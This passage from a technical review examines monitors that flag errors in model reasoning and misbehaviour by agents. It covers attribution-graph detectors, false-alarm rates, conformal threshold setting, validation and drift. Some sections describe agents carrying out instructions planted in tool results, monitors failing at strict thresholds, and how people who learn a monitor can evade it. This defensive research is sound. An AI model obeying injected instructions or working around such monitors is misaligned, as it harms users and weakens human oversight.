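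CRV builds the graph at the step's last token, so the graph shows how the model predicts what comes after the step. Zhao and colleagues also tried building it at the last token before the step. AUROC fell from 92.5% to 86.0% on arithmetic and from 75.9% to 68.7% on Boolean problems, but stayed at about 70% on word problems. Part of the signal is therefore present before the model writes the step, when a monitor could still prevent the error.

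### The problems and their labels

The tests used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Boolean expressions such as "(True and False) or True", arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and school-level word problems from GSM8K. The Boolean and arithmetic expressions had three to ten operators.

Zhao and colleagues labelled each step in the Boolean and arithmetic solutions with two checks. Llama 3.3 70B judged whether the step was correct, and a program prompted the smaller model for the simplified expression and tested whether the expression's value had changed. For example, after the step 3 + 5 = 8, (3 + 5) × 2 should become 8 × 2. They kept a step only if both checks agreed, and dropped everything after the first wrong step in a solution. For GSM8K, they used only the Llama judge.

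This procedure seems to have discarded most of the errors. The model got about 3,900 of the 30,000 longer Boolean expressions wrong, and each of those solutions should contain at least one wrong step. Yet only about 250 of the 126,624 labelled steps (0.2%) are wrong. The researchers acknowledge that requiring agreement makes errors rarer and is more likely to remove ambiguous errors, so those that remain may be easier to detect than typical ones.

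GSM8K has the opposite problem. The model got about 320 of the 1,319 problems wrong, but the judge found a wrong step in roughly 580 solutions. In at least 250 of those solutions, either the model recovered from its mistake or the judge was wrong. Mislabelled steps would lower any detector's score on this dataset.

### Results and false alarms

The baselines were probes and scores based on the model's confidence or on how its activations change from layer to layer. The table gives the best baseline separately for each measure.

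| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, CRV | 75.9% | 92.5% | 70.2% |
| AUROC, best baseline | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |
| False positive rate at 95% detection, CRV | 79.2% | 37.1% | 79.6% |
| False positive rate at 95% detection, best baseline | 88.4% | 63.3% | 86.3% |

CRV's lead on arithmetic held among problems with five, seven and ten operators, so the classifier was not just recognising long expressions.

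The false positive rates are for a threshold at which CRV catches 95% of the wrong steps. Applying these rates to 10,000 steps of each kind would give these results.

| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 20 | 120 | 660 |
| Wrong steps caught | 19 | 114 | 627 |
| Correct steps flagged | 7,901 | 3,664 | 7,436 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.2% | 3.0% | 7.8% |

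On Boolean problems, a flagged step is hardly more likely to be wrong than a step picked at random. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.19%, some 400 times lower than it is. The discarded errors explain only part of the high share of false alarms. Even if 3% of steps were wrong, which is closer to what the model's wrong answers imply, about 96% of the alarms would be false.

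False alarms may be so common because, in a plot of the graph measurements, the wrong steps form a dense cluster inside the wider spread of correct ones. CRV can therefore clear some steps as probably correct, but no region of the plot contains only wrong steps. On arithmetic, CRV could clear 62% of all steps while missing only 5% of the wrong ones. This would be useful before a slower check, but few checks are slower than CRV, and ordinary software can verify arithmetic exactly.

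A higher threshold would catch fewer errors but also raise fewer false alarms. Averaged across all levels of recall, CRV's precision was 29% on arithmetic, 14% on GSM8K and 1% on Boolean problems.

### How much the graph contributes

The graph's shape contributed least to CRV's performance, although Zhao and colleagues describe the method as detecting "structural fingerprints" of errors. Removing the measurements of shape lowered AUROC on arithmetic from 92.5% to 90.9%, while removing the activity and influence of individual nodes lowered it to 88.3%. A monitor can read the features' activity from the transcoders without tracing any links, so it might keep much of the accuracy with less computation. However, the tests did not measure activity separately from influence, and computing influence requires the graph.

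The choice of classifier also matters little. Logistic regression, though simpler, did better than gradient boosting on GSM8K (73.8%) and slightly worse on arithmetic (89.5%).

CRV's advantage over probes may be smaller than the results suggest. The probes in its tests scored 53 to 56%, barely above chance, and on two of the three datasets they worked best on the token embeddings, before the model had done any processing. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained a similar probe to predict whether a whole solution to a competition mathematics problem was wrong. It scored 81% on the Llama model used in CRV's tests and 95% on Qwen2.5-3B. However, judging whole solutions is a different task, and this probe had many more errors to learn from because about half of the Llama model's solutions were wrong. The probe needs only one run of the model.

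### Transfer between kinds of problem

The next table gives AUROC for classifiers trained on one kind of problem and tested on another.

| Trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| GSM8K | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |
| Best baseline | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |

Only one of the six transfers, from arithmetic to Boolean problems, beat the best baseline, which needs no training. Two did worse than chance. Training on all three kinds worked well for arithmetic and GSM8K but lowered performance on Boolean problems by almost 11 points. An operator would therefore need labelled errors from every kind of reasoning the monitor has to cover.

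He, Zhao and colleagues (*CodeCircuit*, 2026) found the same pattern when they applied CRV's approach to lines of code written by Gemma-2-2B. AUROC was 80% for Python, 68% for Java and 72% for C++, but only 53 to 62% when they trained the classifier on one language and tested it on another. They call this generalisation robust because the classifiers still beat the model's own confidence, which scored 51 to 56%. Even classifiers tested on the language they were trained on flagged 78 to 81% of correct lines when set to catch 95% of incorrect ones.

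### Correcting a step by changing one feature

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether CRV could help correct an error. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14, skipping an addition. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers used the measurements behind the flag to find a very active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. They reran the model up to the error and set this feature to zero. The model then added 14 and 7 and reached the correct answer of 147.

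In a second case, the model had to evaluate −(5 + (4 × 9)) and wrote −1 − 41 = −42. When the researchers increased the activity of a multiplication feature, the model instead multiplied −1 by 41 to get −41.

These interventions show that each feature could change which operation the model wrote next. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but only about those two features. Most of the classifier's inputs are totals and averages over the whole graph, so changing one feature does not test whether an unusual average causes errors. Setting a feature in the last layer to zero may also have simply made the word "Multiply" less likely, because that layer is so close to the output. That would help here but cause an error wherever multiplication was correct.

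Both repairs also required a person who knew which operation should come next. A fuller test would change the suggested feature in many flagged steps, change random features for comparison, and count both the steps corrected and the steps damaged. *CodeCircuit* adds one detailed example, in which suppressing a feature fixed a faulty line in a binary search.

Larger tests of a different kind of intervention were less successful. When Yuan and colleagues removed their probe's error direction from the activations during generation, accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points, and the strongest setting lowered it by 6 points on one model. Replacing the activations of a wrong solution with those from a correct one reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 65% to 35%. They conclude that the signal can be used to diagnose errors but not to correct them. A single transcoder feature is a more precise target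 than a whole direction, so their results don't rule out Zhao and colleagues' approach.

### The substitute model

*Circuit Tracing*, the 2025 Anthropic paper that introduced this kind of graph, calls the network with transcoders a "replacement model". The transcoders only approximate the MLPs. According to He and colleagues, the usual remedy is to add the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's output as an error term. The replacement model then gives the same result as the original on that input, but the graph does not show how the error term was computed. Changing a feature can also have different effects in the two models.

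The graphs in *CodeCircuit* also treat attention as fixed. Like conservative propagation, they therefore cannot show why the model attended to the wrong number, which is an obvious way to make a mistake in a word problem.

### Cost and cheaper graphs

Zhao and colleagues say that CRV is too computationally intensive for routine use and present it as a scientific tool. They trained its transcoders on 10 billion tokens of text with 32 H200 GPUs. Based on the sizes they report, the transcoders have about 34 billion parameters in total, more than four times as many as the model they are used to interpret. Applying CRV to another model would require training a new set of transcoders.

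Checking a solution step by step requires a separate graph for each step. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that building one takes seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. At that rate, building the graphs for an eight-step solution would take 8 to 16 minutes on the larger model.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CIE-Scorer, which saves time and memory by tracing only a few tokens in each sentence. It picks tokens that the model was uncertain about and that, if replaced, would change the rest of the sentence or what follows. With CRV's own transcoders, it traced 62 to 69% fewer tokens than CRV and used about half the memory. CRV ran out of memory on two of the four datasets, even on an 80 GB GPU. On the other two,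 CIE-Scorer took 47% and 68% less time and was more accurate (77% against 63%, and 78% against 68%).

CIE-Scorer detects written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, which can happen even when every step is correct. The savings should carry over to finding wrong steps, but the method might be less accurate there.

The graph can also be built without transcoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace influence directly through the MLP's neurons. On a test of grammatical agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are effectively single neurons, and that the features that vary between training runs are mostly those that are not. A graph of neurons would avoid both the need to train transcoders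 and this instability, but it would still need to be tested on reasoning errors.

Someone also has to work out what the features in a graph mean before using them for a repair. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a method for having a language model do this, which was tested on one model and 15 reference graphs.

### Models that search and backtrack

Zhao and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which try several approaches and return to earlier steps, because this behaviour could obscure the computation in a single step. It would also complicate the labels. CRV's data stop at the first wrong step, but a reasoning model may later correct its mistake, so an alarm might interrupt a solution that was going to succeed.

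In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) built such graphs for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Their transcoders learn only how the model's MLPs differ from those of the model it was trained from, which takes far fewer active features. In one example, the model had correctly worked out that the answer was 70, but its most likely next word was "Wait". The graph traced this word mainly to features that promote hesitation and features that respond to the prompt's formatting. The proposed answer had no meaningful influence on the word, and none of the new features appeared to check the answer.

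The parts of the network inherited from the original model might still do some checking. But removing the hesitation and formatting features, about 2.5% of the total, shortened responses by more than half without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. A monitor should therefore not treat "Wait" as a sign that the model has found an error.

The 2026 work on detecting errors in reasoning models mostly uses simpler signals. Yuan and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 85% on the same DeepSeek model. However, on 14 problems that the model solved in only some attempts, the probe did not score the wrong attempts higher, so it may partly be detecting hard problems. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) presents a score that requires no labelled errors. The score measures how activations change across layers and during the reasoning, and separates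 correct from incorrect solutions on reasoning-heavy tasks. The pattern is weaker in subjects that depend mainly on knowledge.

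## Turning scores into alarms that can be relied on

CRV's false alarms greatly outnumbered its correct ones, and any monitor for rare events has the same problem. Suppose attackers manipulate one in 10,000 of an agent's actions. A monitor catches 95% of the manipulated actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Over a million actions, it raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so its precision is about 0.9%.

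### Fewer checks and second checks

The simplest improvement is to check only privileged actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of about a million sampled tool calls appeared to be irreversible. Checking only that share would leave 8,000 actions in the example. If those include all 100 manipulated actions, the monitor would raise 79 false alarms instead of 9,999.

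An alarm can also trigger a second, slower check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this design for the company's coding agent. A fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a small set of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Adding a second stage that reasoned about each flagged action cut the false positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The second stage therefore removed about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the true ones. The table applies these proportions to the example.

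| Arrangement | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every action | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Check every action, then recheck the alarms | 84 | 471 | 15% |
| Check only irreversible actions | 95 | 79 | 55% |
| Check only irreversible actions, then recheck the alarms | 84 | 4 | 96% |

The last two rows are optimistic because they assume the false positive rate stays at 1% for privileged actions. An agent often has to look something up for these actions, and lookups resemble attacks. The rebuilt version of CausalArmor intervened before 18 of 26 harmless privileged actions. At that rate, checking only irreversible actions would produce about 5,500 false alarms and a precision of 1.7%.

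A second check helps most when it uses different evidence from the first. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results, so text planted in those results cannot influence it directly. But when a user asks to cancel a job without naming it, the classifier cannot distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented. An attribution score could help by measuring how much the action depended on the lookup.

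People can be a weak second check on a monitor's alarms. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automatic classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but the decline suggests that frequent false alarms make a monitor's human reviewers less reliable.

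### Counting alarms per task

A false positive rate per check understates how often users are interrupted. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of safe actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task with ten checks is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. With twenty checks it is 64%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) therefore recommends setting the limit on false alarms for whatever unit the operator cares about, such as a whole task.

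Gao also shows that a monitor with a high AUROC can fail at a strict threshold. One probe had an AUROC of 92% for predicting whether an agent would carry out an injected instruction. But at a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of safe cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that are unusable because they would produce far too many false alarms.

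### Choosing a threshold by conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a way to choose a threshold from labelled examples so that the expected error rate stays below a set limit. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to monitors that run during generation. Their monitor receives a safety score after each step and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold $\lambda$. To limit missed detections, the operator collects $n$ labelled bad cases and picks the smallest threshold that satisfies

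$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon,$$

where $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the share of the bad cases that the monitor misses at that threshold and $\epsilon$ is the limit.

With 999 bad cases and a limit of 5%, the rule becomes (misses + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.05, so the monitor may miss at most 49 cases. To set the threshold, the operator records the lowest safety score that each case reached and sorts these scores from highest to lowest. The monitor must catch the 50th case, so the threshold goes just above that case's score.

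The guarantee follows from a ranking argument. If a new bad case comes from the same source as the 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses it only if it lands in the top 50, which has a probability of 5%.

This limit holds on average over all the sets of examples the operator might have collected. With 999 cases, the true miss rate would exceed 5% for nearly half of those sets, but exceed 6.2% for only about one in twenty. Meeting a 5% limit takes at least 19 cases, and with only 19 the alarm must catch all of them. One in twenty sets of that size would give a true miss rate above 14.6%. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version that keeps the error rate below the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Gao calculates that a 5% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent cases.

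The same method can limit false alarms instead, using labelled safe cases and the largest threshold that satisfies the rule. For half the alarms in the opening example to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. Certifying this rate takes more than 10,000 safe actions, which a busy service can collect easily. But limiting one kind of error does not limit the other. When Schirmer and colleagues set a low limit on missed detections, the false alarm rate was high.

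### When the guarantee holds

The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, which means that future cases resemble the labelled ones closely enough that a new case could equally well have been one of them. This is hard to achieve for attacks because real attacks are rare. At one attack per 10,000 actions, an operator would have to review about ten million actions to find 999 real attacks. In practice, most of the labelled attacks will therefore be staged, and the guarantee will cover attacks like those.

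Gao found such a failure on AgentDojo, where thresholds set for at most 10% false alarms produced 18.7 to 20.0% on new tasks. If the new tasks had resembled the old ones, there would have been only about a 0.2% chance of a rate that high. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) adapts the method to data that violate the assumption, but an operator still needs some evidence about how the new cases differ.

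The method's original theorem, in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), also requires the error to move in only one direction as the threshold rises. Missed alarms meet this condition because a higher threshold can only catch more cases. Final harm may not meet it, since an interrupted agent can go on to do something worse. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to what happens after an alarm.

### What the online monitoring study found

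Schirmer and colleagues tested their monitor on mathematical solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B and two sets of harmful conversations. They compared it with e-valuators, sequential hypothesis tests that estimate after each step how much better the scores so far fit a bad output than a good one. An e-valuator raises an alarm when the evidence for a bad output is strong enough.

The single threshold kept false alarms within the limit on every dataset. One version of the e-valuator exceeded the limit on Mistral at the two strictest settings. On mathematics, the e-valuators caught more wrong solutions but much later, while the threshold monitors stopped wrong solutions about halfway through on average. Catching an error earlier saves computation and exposes the user to less of the bad text. E-valuators also cannot guarantee a limit on missed detections.

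The scores in these tests came from external verifiers, separate models trained to judge correctness or safety. The study did not test the method on attribution scores. To apply it to CausalArmor's score, an operator could record how far the highest tool-result score exceeds the score of the user's request in each of 999 attacks, then set the margin so that the guard misses at most 49 of them.

The guarantee would hold even if the scores were unfaithful, but with a weak score the monitor would miss more bad outputs. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with Mistral's own token probabilities, the monitor caught about 50% of wrong solutions at a false alarm limit of 30%, compared with more than 90% with the verifier. CausalArmor's score would probably have a similar problem, because in the matched-case audit, thresholds that flagged no authorised action missed most of the unauthorised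 ones.

### How to validate a monitor

The operator should fix the threshold before running the tests below, since adjusting it afterwards fits it to the test cases.

Each matched pair should differ only in the property the monitor is supposed to detect, such as whether the user authorised a payment. Otherwise the monitor can score well by recognising something else. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) raises this concern about predictors of agent failure. For example, suppose an agent fails 90% of hard tasks and 10% of easy ones, and a monitor gives every hard task the same high score and every easy task the same low one. With equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, the monitor's AUROC is 90%, although it cannot tell a failed run from a successful run of the same task.

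The test set should contain whole tasks or datasets that played no part in training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts using 18 datasets, leaving out one at a time for testing. The results showed that ordinary cross-validation, which mixes examples from every dataset into training and testing, had overstated the area under the curve by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Between 28 and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts that depended on the dataset.

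The operator should reword or reorder the context, confirm that the model's action stays the same, and count how many alarms change. It also helps to check whether the monitor still ranks the same element first, since rewording greatly changed the ranking in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*. A guard that cleans or deletes the top-ranked element depends on that ranking being stable.

*A low-compute baseline.* Token probability is a good baseline for generated text because it requires almost no extra computation, and it accounted for about half of LEMON's apparent advantage once a network was trained to interpret it. The monitor and the baseline should be compared at the same limit on false alarms. In Gao's tests on high-stakes prompts, adding activations to a monitor that read only the text raised detection from 38% to 64% with false alarms limited to 5%. On AgentDojo, with a 10% limit, adding them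 changed none of the decisions about successful attacks.

*Final outcomes.* The last test is to let the monitor intervene and record what the agent eventually does. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) explains why an accurate monitor can still do harm. Let $r$ be the chance that an intervention rescues a failing run and $d$ the chance that it ruins a successful one. If a share $p$ of the runs would fail, intervening gains $pr$ and loses $(1-p)d$, so it helps only when

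$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

In one test on questions that the agents usually answered correctly, interventions lowered one model's success rate by 25 to 30 percentage points.

The same formula applies to flagged actions if $p$ is the monitor's precision. The small live test of AttriGuard gives $r = 12/13$ and $d = 9/9$. If a fraudulent payment is only as bad as a failed task, blocking would do more good than harm only above a precision of 52%. If preventing the fraud is worth 100 times as much as avoiding a failed task, the required precision falls to about 1.1%, still slightly above the 0.9% in the opening example.

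### What breaks a validated monitor

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, updated the models and tested the unchanged probes again. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, lowered the probes' area under the curve by at least 5 points in only 1 to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54% of cases. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that look similar were the most stable.

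The information had usually moved within the activations rather than disappeared. Realigning the activations, which requires no labelled examples, repaired all 111 damaged probes in a follow-up test. Duan recommends revalidating probes after any fine-tuning. Attention-based classifiers probably need the same check because they also learn weights for a particular model's internals, and even LEMON lost accuracy on new models. Leave-one-out has no learned weights, but its threshold can still become outdated if the new model is more confident in its outputs.

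A new prompt format can cause false alarms even when the model stays the same. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested injection detectors on prompts in new formats, such as prompts placed inside the structured text that tools often return. The new formats mainly caused the detectors to flag more harmless prompts, because the detectors had learned to associate certain formats with attacks. For attribution monitors, a longer system prompt also changes the lookback ratio, and dividing tool results differently changes every element's score.

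A proxy model can diverge from the agent it helps monitor when the operator upgrades the agent but keeps the old proxy. The proxy's scores then reflect what would have influenced its own choice, which may no longer be what influenced the agent's. The operator can check for this without log-probabilities by taking a sample of actions, removing the element that the proxy scored highest for each one, and running the agent again several times. If the agent usually still takes the same action, and removing other elements changes the action more often, the proxy is no longer a good guide to what influences the agent.

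People who learn how a monitor works can change their behaviour to avoid it, so error rates from past cases may not hold for future ones.

Some of these changes show up in the scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compares the distribution of recent scores with an earlier one. This detected 86.8% of staged changes, after about 40 steps on average with a window of 100 scores. Most of the staged changes replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, a much larger shift than a few new attacks would cause. The test also doesn't measure whether the monitor has become less accurate, so an operator should rerun a fixed set of labelled attacks and ordinary tasks on a schedule and after every update.

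### What to do after an alarm

The right response depends on how much harm a delay would prevent and how often that kind of alarm is wrong.

| Alarm | Immediate response | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| A tool result dominates a privileged action | Hold the call | Compare the action with what the user permitted |
| A statement has little support from its source | Keep the answer but mark the statement | Compare the statement with the source |
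| A reasoning step looks wrong | Let the model finish but hold the answer | Recalculate the step or solve the problem again |
| An answer is becoming harmful | Pause the text | Have a stronger classifier read the whole exchange |
| The scores have drifted | Treat the old error rates as unreliable | Label recent cases and recalibrate |

If a held tool call falls outside what the user permitted, the guard can clean the tool result and have the agent choose again, as CausalArmor does. The guard must check the new call too, because the agent may repeat the attack in another form. When Claude Code blocks a call, it tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. Anthropic notes that false alarms are tolerable under this design because the agent usually needs only one retry after each.

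A weakly supported statement may still be true, so the application should delete it only if the second check finds no support and the user wants only information from the source. Otherwise, visibly marking the statement is probably enough. The application should be even more cautious about acting on reasoning alarms, since the model may still correct its own error.

Harmful answers justify a faster response because the user reads the text as it appears. To limit pauses, an operator can set two thresholds on a probe's score, as in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The probe decides the cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a language model, which uses more computation, decides those in between. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) similarly uses a probe to choose which exchanges a second classifier reads. Moving the two thresholds closer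 together saves computation but leaves more doubtful cases to the probe.
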